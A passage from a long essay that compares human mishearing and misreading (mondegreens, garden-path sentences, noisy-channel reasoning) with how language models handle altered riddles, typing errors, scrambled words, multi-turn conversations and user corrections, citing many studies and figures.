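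This is the closest match between people and models in any of these experiments. A distracted reader seems to take in the main words and use knowledge of the world to guess how they fit together. In terms of the formula, distraction makes the small words weaker evidence, so the prior counts for more.

### Newer models with reasoning switched on

Much stronger models have replaced most of those in the studies above. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy, with reasoning at its highest setting. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

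They were less consistent when they had to be right every time. The questions come in groups of four, consisting of an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers picked at random are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from the c correct ones. A single mistake in six tries cuts the score for that question to 5/15, or one third. The score for the group is the product of the scores for its four questions. On this measure, the top five models averaged 85.8%.

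A strong expectation would tend to produce the same wrong answer every time, so a model that is right on five tries out of six has probably made a random error rather than followed a familiar pattern. If the top five models' mistakes had been scattered at random, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would have been about 60%. The actual figure was much higher, so the mistakes must have been concentrated on particular questions. However, 73% of all wrong answers came from misjudging images, for example by miscounting objects.

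Kelly and colleagues did find the kind of error that Fascendini and colleagues studied. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one or accepted a false premise. These errors made up roughly 440 of all 58,752 answers, or less than 1%. The rate must have been higher on questions that could prompt such errors, since many of the 544 questions could not. Another language model sorted the errors, so the 8% is approximate.

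The selection of questions affects the comparison in two ways. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one older model had got wrong, which makes the test harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. They also removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved, which hides mistakes that people and models share. Three of the four people answered a candidate question about an event that never happened by naming a real treaty, which is the same kind of error a model makes when it accepts a false premise.

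Reasoning clearly helped on questions in words, in a group that covered everyday reasoning and language, including implied meanings and events that never happened. Gemini 4 Argon's consistency score rose from 52.8% with no recorded reasoning to 88.9% at the high setting, and the older Gemini 3.6 Flash's rose from 5.9% to 48.5%. The group contained only 18 sets of questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but gains this large suggest that Fascendini and colleagues' models would have done better on the twins if they had reasoned first. The next step is to run the 30 pairs on the newest models with reasoning on and off.

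Earlier reasoning models sometimes reinterpreted an altered problem as the familiar one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a variant of the Fibonacci puzzle, in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows along the Fibonacci sequence. In the variant, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly, but the reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be "temporarily infertile", and calculated the usual sequence.

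*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) found that reasoning models did clearly better than others on simple problems. However, the reasoning models' scores still varied a great deal between versions of a problem with the same structure and difficulty. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity both to notice a changed word and to explain it away.

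### A stored answer or a repaired question

A model can give the familiar answer for two reasons. It may infer that the user meant the familiar question and made a mistake in writing it, which would be a repair, as in the noisy-channel account. Or it may take in the altered words but still give the stored answer because the puzzle looks familiar. In that case, the model has not misread the prompt, so the error is less like a mondegreen.

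The models' explanations contain examples of both. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants, a condemned man must choose between a room with fires, a room with armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three days. In the usual version, the lions haven't eaten in three years and are dead. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all chose the lions. All three repeated "3 days" correctly but claimed the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. They gave the usual version's answer and supported it with a false claim about how long lions can go without food.

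(The official answer to this variant is the room with the fires, because the text puts them in a "fireplace". That is debatable, but it doesn't make hungry lions safe.)

In the usual version of a puzzle about ants, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the solver has to find the probability that at least two of them collide. Only two of the eight possible combinations of directions avoid a collision, so the answer is 3/4. In the variant, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they cannot collide. Three models answered 3/4, and one repaired the prompt, writing that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

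This repair is sensible, because an ant that can only go clockwise isn't picking at random. A person might also suspect a mistake in the question, and the model's answer included the assumption it had made. The case of the infertile rabbits is similar, except that the wording contained no contradiction. The model changed it because the literal question seemed too easy to be worth asking.

Counting the changed words would help distinguish repair from retrieval. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a person who means the original cowboy riddle writes the wrong day once in 10,000 times. A model that used the noisy-channel rule would answer the original riddle only if it estimated that version to be more than about 10,000 times as common as the altered one. A model could make that estimate if the original appeared often in its training text and the altered version never did. That estimate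 would be bad for real users, since someone who types "Monday" almost certainly means Monday.

The echo riddle's twin is much further from its original. It begins "I speak with a mouth and hear with ears" and later mentions a body that feels the wind, and the answer is a person. Turning it back into the original takes at least five changes. If each has a probability of one in 10,000 and they occur independently, the original would have to be 10²⁰ times as common as the twin. No realistic prior is that strong, so a model that still answered "an echo" would not be repairing the user's words. Errors should become rare as the number of changes grows if repair is the main cause, but should continue for as long as the model recognizes the riddle if the main cause is retrieval.

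Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that models are right to expect tricks, since nearly every riddle in their training text has one. They reply that their conclusion would still hold, because the models fail to check whether the problem needs a trick. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to judge how well models reason. But to predict the models' errors, we need to know what causes them, because repair and retrieval lead to different predictions about which twins will fool a model.

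Instructions could also separate retrieval from repair. Telling a model that the question contains no typing errors should reduce repairs but have little effect on retrieval. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to read the problem twice, use no memorized solutions and avoid assuming "standard" interpretations. Accuracy on the variants rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points for the five open models. Because the prompt discouraged both retrieval and repair, the improvement doesn't show which had caused the errors.

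Some of the evidence may already exist, because Fascendini and colleagues' models wrote a one-sentence explanation with every answer, and the researchers have published their data. If an explanation for the twin of the cowboy riddle says he left on the day he arrived, that would point to repair, while one that repeats "Monday" and still offers a trick would point to retrieval. Many explanations will mention neither day, but each model answered every twin ten times, so there should be enough to compare.

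## What models do with misspelled, scrambled and missing text

The noisy-channel account's second prediction is that models rely more on expectation as the input gets more damaged. The altered riddles could not test this because they were complete and correctly spelled. If the prediction holds, the words around a damaged word should matter little when the damage is slight and a lot when it is severe.

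### From fragments back to a word

A typing error that a person barely notices can completely change the tokens a model receives for a word. For many models, "relationship" is a single token, but "relatinioshp" is split into several. None of them means anything like "relationship", and some may be rare.

The model then updates the numbers that represent each token in a series of stages called layers. In the early layers, it adds information from the earlier pieces of a split word to the numbers for the last piece. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the whole word could usually be read from those numbers after three to five layers, although some words took up to 15. For 23% of the words that the tokenizer had split, the whole word could not be read at any layer.

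*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes how models join the pieces of a split word, based on twelve models from eight families. Attention, which lets a token draw on earlier ones, carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last piece. The next part of the layer combines this signal with the last piece's own numerical representation. The researchers used correctly spelled words that they had split artificially, so their results don't explain how a model corrects a misspelled word.

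*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fragments of misspelled words often attract more than their share of a model's attention. When the researchers reduced the attention to unusual tokens, accuracy fell further, by up to 31 percentage points on school math problems, apparently because the model uses the fragments to work out the intended word. In another test, on 100 math problems with typing errors, they replaced the numbers that initially represent about three fragments per problem with those of nearby tokens from the correct text. Accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% for the undamaged problems.

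### Scrambled words with and without their context

Strong models can cope with badly scrambled text. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao and colleagues reported that GPT-4 handled it almost perfectly, but they compared only the model's inputs with its outputs.

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, looked inside three Llama models, with 1 billion, 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They took 7,556 samples from a reading-comprehension test and chose a long word in each. They scrambled none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its inner letters, leaving the first and last in place. They also varied the context in five steps, from the full sentence to a row of underscores around the scrambled word. At each layer, they compared the scrambled word with the original:

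similarity = (x_o · x_s) / (‖x_o‖ ‖x_s‖)

Here x_o is the list of numbers for the intact word and x_s is the list for the last piece of the scrambled word. The result is 1 if the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The similarity was close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, so the repair was almost complete, but it reached only about 0.5 when all of them were scrambled. The amount of context made very little difference at any level of scrambling, though the results for light scrambling were slightly worse when the whole sentence was missing.

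This counts against a simple version of the expectation account. If models relied more on context as words became harder to recognize, losing the context should have done most harm to the most scrambled words. People do shift towards context in this way, according to the research on human reading that Wei and colleagues review.

However, the experiment required little use of context. A long word that keeps all its letters, with the first and last in place, usually has only one possible solution. In the formula's terms, the likelihood of every other word is close to zero, so even a reader who followed the noisy-channel rule perfectly would hardly need the sentence. An exception is "cvsonreatoin", which could be "conversation" or "conservation". A set of such ambiguous words would test the use of context much better. Short words would also help, because they have more neighbors.

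Taking away the sentence removes expectations based on context, but not those based on how common a word is. Wei and colleagues did not vary word frequency. They used only words that the tokenizer keeps whole, which tend to be common. The models may have repaired "relatinioshp" easily partly because "relationship" is a common word.

Similarity is an internal measure, so a score of 0.5 does not mean the model would get half of its answers right. Wei and colleagues checked that lower similarity usually went with larger changes in how the model would continue the text, but they did not ask the models questions about the scrambled words.

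The largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, behaved differently. Its representations of heavily scrambled words became more like those of the originals in the earlier layers, then less like them in the later ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that large models reinterpret such words as something unrelated. This would resemble a mondegreen if the new meaning were that of another familiar word. But the drop in similarity shows only that the representation moved away from the original word, not that it moved towards another one.

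### What typing errors do to answers

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, added typing errors to questions for open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They left numbers alone so that the right answers stayed the same. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error, and then it fell quickly. With an error in every word, accuracy on school math problems fell by 30 to 40 percentage points.

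Putting three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as putting one error in each of 50%, although the total number of errors was similar. Words are usually still recognizable with one wrong letter, but often not with three. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that repair depends mainly on what remains of the word itself.

When Hu and colleagues deleted articles and prepositions, accuracy fell by only 0.2% in relative terms, compared with 5.9% when they replaced letters at random. The remaining words were evidently enough for these questions. Relying on the remaining words could be a weakness when a small word reverses the meaning, as in the sentence about the bartender and the cocktail that GPT-4o often misread while doing sums.

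Models also seem to have learned which errors are likely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, simulated typing errors in 12 languages, using each language's keyboard layout. The 18 open models they tested performed better with these errors than with similar ones that ignored the layout, possibly because the training text contained many real typing errors. Hu and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction. Hitting a neighboring key lowered performance by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for an arbitrary key.

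Scanning errors, in which software mistakes one printed character for another, did even less harm. When Zhu and colleagues simulated them in a fifth of the words in math problems, a 70-billion-parameter Llama solved 93% of the problems, compared with 95% of the clean versions. Swapping adjacent letters in only a tenth of the words reduced the figure to 79%, even though this broke the text into fewer unfamiliar pieces. Zhu and colleagues think that scanning errors produce pieces the model has seen before. In the noisy-channel account, familiarity with common errors is part of the noise model. But these results don't prove that language models calculate with a noise model, since some errors may leave more of the word intact.

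Newer models still lose accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four tests, with errors in a tenth of the words:

| GPT-5.4 setting | No errors | Neighboring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Reasoning seems to have made the damage worse. But Hu and colleagues found that replacing letters at random lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 7.3 percentage points without reasoning and had no measurable effect with it.

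Part of the disagreement may come from numbers, which Zhu and colleagues did not protect from alteration. If a typing error turns 16 into 61, a model that calculates correctly with 61 has read the prompt accurately but is marked wrong. Among math problems that their four smaller models had originally solved, swapped letters or digits led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they changed a number and 33% otherwise. But altered numbers are unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4 with reasoning fell from 89% to 70% on a yes-or-no reading test. Both comparisons are also small, and Hu and colleagues' covers one model and 164 math problems.

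A wrong answer in these studies may also not be a misreading. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the right answer was 14 and the model answered 4, a number it had copied from the problem. That looks more like failing to solve the problem than mistaking it for a more familiar one. And when Hu and colleagues ran the same undamaged questions twice, 7.5% of the results changed. Accuracy therefore measures how much typing errors hurt performance, but not how often a model has replaced the user's word with a similar but more common one.

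### When the familiar word replaces the printed one

Tests of models that read images give a more direct count. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) created 781 pictures for *When VLMs Trust Context*, each with a misspelled word in a scene that suggests the normal spelling, such as a sign reading "dolphiin" next to a dolphin. They asked 15 models to return only the text inside a red box, then sorted the replies into the printed spelling, the normal spelling and anything else.

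On clear images, the models returned the normal spelling between 8.5% and 58.5% of the time, averaging 26.4%. Other errors averaged 6.1%, so about four in five wrong transcriptions were the normal spelling. Blurring the text increased these substitutions in all 15 models. For GPT-5.5, they rose from 19.5% to 40.2%, while other errors rose only from 2.4% to 3.5%.

The scene also contributed to the errors. GPT-5.2's substitutions fell from 29.6% to 11.0% when the researchers covered everything outside the red box with gray. This drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers kept only images whose text was legible without the scene. They also designed the pictures to provoke this error, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models misread ordinary signs.

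These results match the prediction, unlike Wei and colleagues' results, probably because blur and scrambling damage text differently. Blur makes the letters themselves ambiguous, so several spellings fit the image and a model can use expectation to choose between them. A typed prompt gives the model exact characters, however scrambled they are. Only the word the user meant to type is uncertain, and a long word can usually be identified without context.

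Reasoning did not reliably keep models from changing the printed spelling. In the two smaller sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the reasoning version made many more substitutions than the ordinary one (37.9% against 19.5% in the smallest). In one case, the reasoning model repeated the printed "uher", questioned it and answered "usher". The model that decided the infertile rabbits must be only "temporarily infertile" made much the same mistake.

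In a chat, this habit would usually help, because someone who types "dolphiin" almost certainly wants to know about dolphins. It does harm when exact spelling matters, as in product codes, unusual names and questions about spelling. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Gemini still wrongly answered a question about the number of Rs in "strawberry" when the word had an extra R and a confusing parenthesis followed. The parenthesis may have contributed to the error, so the example doesn't prove that Gemini had corrected the spelling.

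### Errors that form another real word

Some typing errors produce a different, correctly spelled word. The tokens are ordinary, so only the surrounding text can show that anything is wrong. Under the noisy-channel rule, a reader keeps the typed word unless another is much more probable in that context.

Suppose someone asking about goats types b instead of g. In "What do boats eat?", the verb reveals the error. But "How much does a boat cost?" is an ordinary question. A model that answered with the price of a boat would be following the rule correctly but wouldn't tell the user what they wanted to know.

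Japanese typing produces many errors of this kind. People usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters, and software offers written forms with that sound. Choosing the wrong one gives a real word with an unrelated meaning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested eleven open models on 384 multiple-choice questions with such errors added. Average accuracy fell only from 60.9% to 60.5%. Swapped keystrokes, which often turn into nonsense after conversion, lowered it to 56.2%, and wrong keys to 54.2%.

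In one question, "currently" became "original sin", because both are pronounced "genzai" in Japanese. The question was about which Nintendo console has a controller with eight buttons, and the model still answered correctly. It may have worked out the intended word, but it could also have ignored the wrong one, since the question already said "2024" and the researchers left the answer choices undamaged. Real-word errors are probably more dangerous when the wrong word is the subject of the question, like "boat", than when the answer doesn't depend on it.

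Numbers are the hardest case, since no dictionary can reveal that 61 should have been 16.

Correction software can introduce real-word errors. Zhu and colleagues built a program that flagged suspicious words and replaced each with the most common word within two letter changes. This is a crude noisy-channel reader, because it chooses among close matches by word frequency alone. It restored 67% of the damaged words, and a version limited to one letter change restored 70%. Neither version reliably improved accuracy for any of the four models on either of two tests.

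Zhu and colleagues argue that a confident wrong correction does more harm than the original fragments, because the fragments look wrong. Once a program has changed "GAM" to "GAN", as in Shim and colleagues' example, the model that answers the prompt receives an ordinary technical term with no sign that it is an error.

### Mentioning repairs and being warned about errors

A model that repairs a word could easily say so, for instance by adding "assuming you meant a goat". The accuracy studies did not count how often models do this. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) provides indirect evidence from errors inserted into models' own answers. While 19 open models answered simple factual questions, Cetoli's program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "canoe". For every model, the text that followed was more surprising on average, but the share of replies in which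 the model remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% to 46%.

In some replies, the model corrected itself. Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra", then "Wait, I mean Canberra". A Qwen model treated an inserted "doormat" as a mistake in the user's question, although the question was fine. Most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word, which a single typing error in a prompt would rarely cause. The experiment supports the idea that models can register an error without mentioning it, but the percentages probably don't apply to users' typing errors.

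Researchers can also study repairs by asking a model to make them. Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite damaged prompts before answering. Accuracy rose from 65% to 73% on math problems with neighboring-key errors, but fell from 73% to 13% on the yes-or-no reading test. They attribute the drop to the model rewriting parts of the passage that the question depended on. Guessing would have given about 50%, so many of the replies were probably not usable answers.

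The noisy-channel account's third prediction is that a model will repair more errors if it expects them. Warning a model about errors would test this. Zhu and colleagues tried a "noise-aware" prompt on the same model, with 100 questions in each condition. Accuracy fell from 73% to 58% and from 73% to 65% in two comparisons on the reading test. It also fell in two comparisons on the math problems, from 65% to 61% and from 67% to 60%.

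Excessive repair could explain this, but so could an 8-billion-parameter model's difficulty with an extra instruction. To distinguish the two, researchers could give models undamaged prompts containing rare but correct terms, with and without a warning about possible errors, and count how often the models answer about a similar, more common term instead. If the warning makes models answer questions about "GAM" as if they were about "GAN", expecting errors has caused the misreading.

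## Whether a wrong reading survives correction

Expecting errors can lead a reader to replace a correct word, but it doesn't explain why anyone would keep the wrong word after learning the right one. Under the noisy-channel formula, nobody should. The formula works the same way however late the evidence arrives. For two readings, A and B, and two independent pieces of evidence, e₁ and e₂:

odds of A over B = P(A)/P(B) × P(e₁ | A)/P(e₁ | B) × P(e₂ | A)/P(e₂ | B)

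The order of multiplication makes no difference, so a reading gains no advantage from coming first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child who has heard the ballad favors "Lady Mondegreen" by 20 to one. The child then sees the printed text, which is 1,000 times as probable if the line is "laid him on the green" than if it is "Lady Mondegreen". The odds are now 50 to one in favor of the real words.

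*Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise* argues that mishearing is a natural result of rational listening, whereas earlier researchers had blamed a weak ability to suppress tempting responses. Rational listening may explain how a mistake begins, but it takes a further cause to explain lock-in, which is keeping a first reading after evidence against it has arrived.

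The formula suggests two ways a listener can get stuck on the wrong words. One is to rule out the right words completely, just as HEARSAY could never identify a cough. The other is to count the same evidence repeatedly. A recording sounds the same every time, so replaying it adds little evidence. But a listener who started from even odds and treated 20 hearings as independent, each giving two-to-one evidence for the wrong words, would end up favoring them by about a million to one.

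### First guesses about blurred pictures

In 1964, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed adults blurred pictures of common objects that gradually became clearer. The more blurred a picture was at the start, the worse people did at identifying it (described in Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005, *Object identification in preschool children and adults*). Bruner and Potter proposed that people form wrong guesses about a very blurred picture, and that these guesses then interfere with recognizing it.

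Bernstein and colleagues found the same delay in 48 children aged three to five and in 16 adults, whether they blurred, shrank or cropped the pictures or added visual noise. However, they kept the total viewing time equal, so when a picture started out clearer, each image stayed on the screen twice as long, which may have helped people recognize it. The adults also typed only about six wrong guesses each over 48 pictures, so if wrong guesses caused the delay, people must have made most of them without typing them.

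Other researchers doubted the explanation early on. *The Role of Cognitive Factors in the Recognition of Ambiguous Visual Stimuli* reports that people who made many early guesses were more likely to recognize a picture early, although making many guesses may keep a person from settling on one. *Perception as hypothesis testing* (1978) concludes that there is no real evidence that early ambiguous views impair perception. The experiments therefore show that a poor first look can delay recognition, but they are weaker evidence that people cling to a wrong guess.

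### Misreadings that outlast the sentence

Garden-path sentences, which lead readers into one interpretation and then rule it out, test this more directly because researchers know what the first reading will be. In "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take the deer to be what Bill hunted. Then they reach "ran", which needs "the deer" as its subject, so the sentence never specifies what Bill hunted.

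In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001), 36 students read garden-path sentences at their own pace and then answered questions such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" They wrongly answered yes 28.6% of the time. This rose to 43.7% when the sentence mentioned "the deer that was brown and graceful", which delayed the correction. In control sentences, where Bill hunted a pheasant, the figures were 10.7% and 16.3%. The students were about as confident in these wrong answers as in their correct ones.

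Some of the students may have reasonably inferred their answer, since a man is hunting and there is a deer nearby. The control sentences don't rule this out, because the pheasant gives Bill something else to hunt. Changing the order to "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" gives a fairer comparison. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tried this and found no statistically reliable difference for sentences about plausible prey (p = 0.065).

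They did find a clear difference with verbs like "wash". "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" means that the boy washed himself, so there is no good reason to infer that he washed the dog. People still made that mistake more often than when the sentence began with the dog. Slattery et al. (2013) cite several other studies in which initial misreadings seemed to linger, and note that researchers disagree about the cause. Christianson and colleagues think readers repair the sentence just enough to make sense of its ending and leave the rest of their first interpretation in place.

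### Mondegreens after the listener learns the lyric

To test directly whether a mondegreen survives correction, researchers could ask listeners what they hear, show them the real lyric and play the song again, preferably once more a few weeks later. No published study seems to have done this, and Pinker's anecdote about the stubborn student can't substitute for one.

The closest experiment is in *Mondegreens and Soramimi as a Method to Induce Misperceptions of Speech Content* (Beck, Kardatzki and Ethofer, 2014). (Soramimi are lyrics misheard as words in another language, as when "I got the power" is heard as the German name "Agathe Bauer".) The researchers played clips from 61 songs to 23 German speakers, then played them again while showing the misheard version. In a third round, without the text, listeners rated how strongly they misheard each clip. They reported at least slight mishearing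 in 42.6% of the German clips and 33.5% of the English ones.

Listeners rated their familiarity with each song on a scale that ran up to knowing the text, and these ratings had no reliable relationship with how strongly they misheard it. They misheard more clips when they already knew the mondegreen. For German songs, they misheard 72.1% of the clips when they knew the wrong version and 40.5% when it was new to them. For English songs, the figures were 74.0% and 30.0%.

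These results suggest, but do not establish, that a person can know the real words and still hear the wrong ones. Somebody who claims to know a song's lyrics may have learned them with the mondegreen included. Some listeners already knew a mondegreen because they had misheard the song that way themselves, so they may have been especially prone to it. The researchers also relied on people's own reports of what they heard, after telling them what they might hear.

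In the popular article *This is why you mishear popular song lyrics*, Watson (2019) goes further, claiming that a misheard version can stick even after people learn the correct lyrics. Watson draws on an interview with Ethofer but gives no data. In a survey by the word-game site YourDictionary, 69% of fans preferred their misheard lyrics after finding out the real ones. But people can prefer a wrong lyric and still hear the right one, so this doesn't show that the mishearing persisted.

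Research on distorted speech gives a reason to expect correction to work. *Predictive processing increases intelligibility of acoustically distorted speech* reports that people understood 41% of the distorted material at first and 95% after hearing clear versions of the same sentences. Comprehension of sentences they heard only in distorted form rose from 45% to 53%. Each set contained only six sentences, so memory may have helped, but the right words can evidently change how a poor signal sounds.

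The wrong words may also make a lyric sound clearer. According to *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, degraded speech sounds clearest after matching text, and text that partly matches the sounds helps more than text that doesn't match at all. A mondegreen matches most of the sounds in the real lyric, so someone who expects "kiss this guy" may hear it quite clearly, which would make the mistake feel confirmed each time the song plays.

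Listeners can also revise a mishearing without help. *The effect of modality onset asynchrony and processing time* describes people who repeated a sentence twice and corrected some of their first errors on the second attempt. People listening to a song have less chance to do this because the next line arrives immediately, and they have little reason to try because a misheard lyric rarely has consequences.

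### Models reading a single sentence

Amouyal and colleagues asked people and language models the same questions about garden-path sentences and their reordered versions. On questions about the tempting misreading, such as whether the man hunted the deer, people answered correctly only 37.0% of the time. They scored 95.4% on simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, so they had generally understood the ending. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, averaged 78%.

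The comparison favors the models. People saw one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds each, and had five seconds to answer. The models received the whole sentence at once, along with sample questions and correct answers. The researchers also counted "yes" as wrong for the hunting sentences, although "not necessarily" would be the most accurate answer. A model that took the sentences more literally than most people do would therefore score higher, even if it were no better at revising a first reading.

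Like people, many models did worse when the misreading was plausible and when the sentence led them toward it. The researchers also asked models to split each sentence into two shorter ones. Almost all the models were at least 90% accurate with the reordered sentences, but every model did worse with the garden-path versions. The image generator DALL-E 3 wrongly drew the boy washing the dog for the garden-path sentence but drew the reordered one correctly.

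Similar errors can have different causes. Amouyal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that language models represent several possible structures for a garden-path sentence at once. A reader who did that would only need to give the right structure more weight on reaching "ran", rather than recover one they had discarded. Stronger models have since replaced all those tested, so 78% is a poor guide to how well current models read such sentences.

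### Early assumptions in a conversation

Models have more trouble when the evidence against a first reading arrives after they have answered. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on 600 instructions that they had split into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. One conversation began, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages added that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

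Scores averaged 39% lower than when models received the full instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces together as a list scored 95.1% as high as with the original instruction, so the new wording did not cause the drop. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a complete answer too early and then relied on it too heavily. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

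In a follow-up test, the simulated user revealed all the pieces and then repeated them in one final message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when given the same list in a new conversation. Only what the model and the user had already written could have caused the difference.

The experiment did not compare models with people, and its users revealed unusually little at a time. The models' first answers were also more often guesses about missing information than misreadings of what was there. But the results do show that a model can receive a complete, clear request and still do worse because of an earlier attempt.

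Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, repeated the math task and got similar results. When they removed the model's earlier replies and kept the user's messages, performance partly recovered. They then examined 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations, and another model flagged 14.3% of the replies as spoiled by an earlier answer. Most often, GPT-5.2 had stuck with the content or style of an earlier answer although the user had corrected it or added new details. In one conversation, a user who had received code for one plotting method asked for a different method, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old one.

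To test whether conversation length caused the errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. In the three most common categories, none of the 96 flagged errors appeared in the new replies. Some would probably have disappeared on any second attempt, because the researchers had selected replies that went wrong the first time. But it is hard to explain by chance why all of them disappeared, so the content of the earlier replies was probably the main cause.

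A model's misreading of a prompt can persist because the chat program normally sends the model the whole conversation, including its own answers, for each reply. In most text, later passages agree with earlier ones, so a model trained to continue text is likely to stay consistent with what it has already written. Its first interpretation then affects the next reply twice, once when it reads the user's words and again when it reads its own answer, even though that answer adds no new information about what the user meant.

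An early mistake doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' partly written solutions to school math problems and had the models continue. Llama 3.3 70B's success rate fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, but DeepSeek-R1's fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. The problems contained the correct numbers from the start, so a model could check its work against them. In Laban and Hayashi's conversations, R1 had to answer before it had all the facts, and it did as badly as other models.

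### When the user objects

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested what models do with an explicit complaint. They asked two models to improve faulty answers, sometimes giving them a user's feedback. Some faults were planted, and others came from real conversations. The table shows the share of faults each model fixed.

| Model | Planted, no feedback | Planted, with feedback | Real, no feedback | Real, with feedback |
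|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case, and the larger model rarely failed with it. The figures for real conversations are less certain because another model labeled whether each fault was fixed, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human's.

The study does not directly measure recovery from a misread prompt. The answers usually came from other models, so the two models were usually not revising their own interpretations. The researchers also left out feedback that applied only to one user, such as a request for a vegan recipe after a model had suggested an ordinary pasta dish. Complaints about a misreading are often of this kind, because the answer may suit most people who type those words but not the user who complained.

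A complaint may not identify the mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite. Every flight the assistant suggests will be wrong. When the traveler rejects one, the assistant learns that that flight is unsuitable, but not which of its recorded requirements is false.

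They solve this by keeping some doubt about every recorded requirement. A flight that meets a requirement gets a weight of ρ, the assumed reliability of the record. One that breaks it gets (1 − ρ) × q, where q reflects how likely such a mistake would be. Multiplying the weights for all the requirements shows which flights remain plausible. Suppose the assistant has recorded "before 6 p.m.", "direct" and "under $300", with ρ = 0.9 and, for simplicity, q = 1. A direct evening flight under $300 gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. An assistant that treated its records as certain would give this flight zero and never suggest it.

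The method then checks the most doubtful requirement with the user or drops it. In conversations where a model had to work out what the user had in mind, this cut the average number of extra turns needed after a failure by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative. This assumes that users answer the checks correctly. The improvement suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the mistake, so a user can help by naming it.

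### Giving way when the first answer was right

Being easy to correct is useful only if the model doesn't also abandon correct answers. Laban and Hayashi cite the earlier FlipFlop experiment, in which challenging models with questions such as "Are you sure?" lowered their performance. Silver and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models that reviewed their own answers without new information often did worse afterwards. Both experiments predate current models, so they don't show how easily current models abandon correct answers.

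A test of correction should therefore measure two rates:

C = P(change | first answer wrong) − P(change | first answer right)

A model that gives in to every objection scores zero, as does one that never changes its answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured only how well models fixed faulty answers, so we cannot tell from their results whether the models judged well or were generally inclined to agree.

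A model should yield more readily when a user corrects its reading of a prompt than when a user disputes a fact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's factual answer is 95% likely to be right, and that users challenge 60% of wrong answers but only 5% of right ones. A challenge then lowers the odds that the answer is right from 19 to one to about 1.6 to one, so the model should check the answer but not automatically reverse it. But users are the authority on what they meant, so if someone writes "No, I did mean GAM", the model has almost no reason to keep reading it as "GAN".

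### Whether models or listeners are easier to correct

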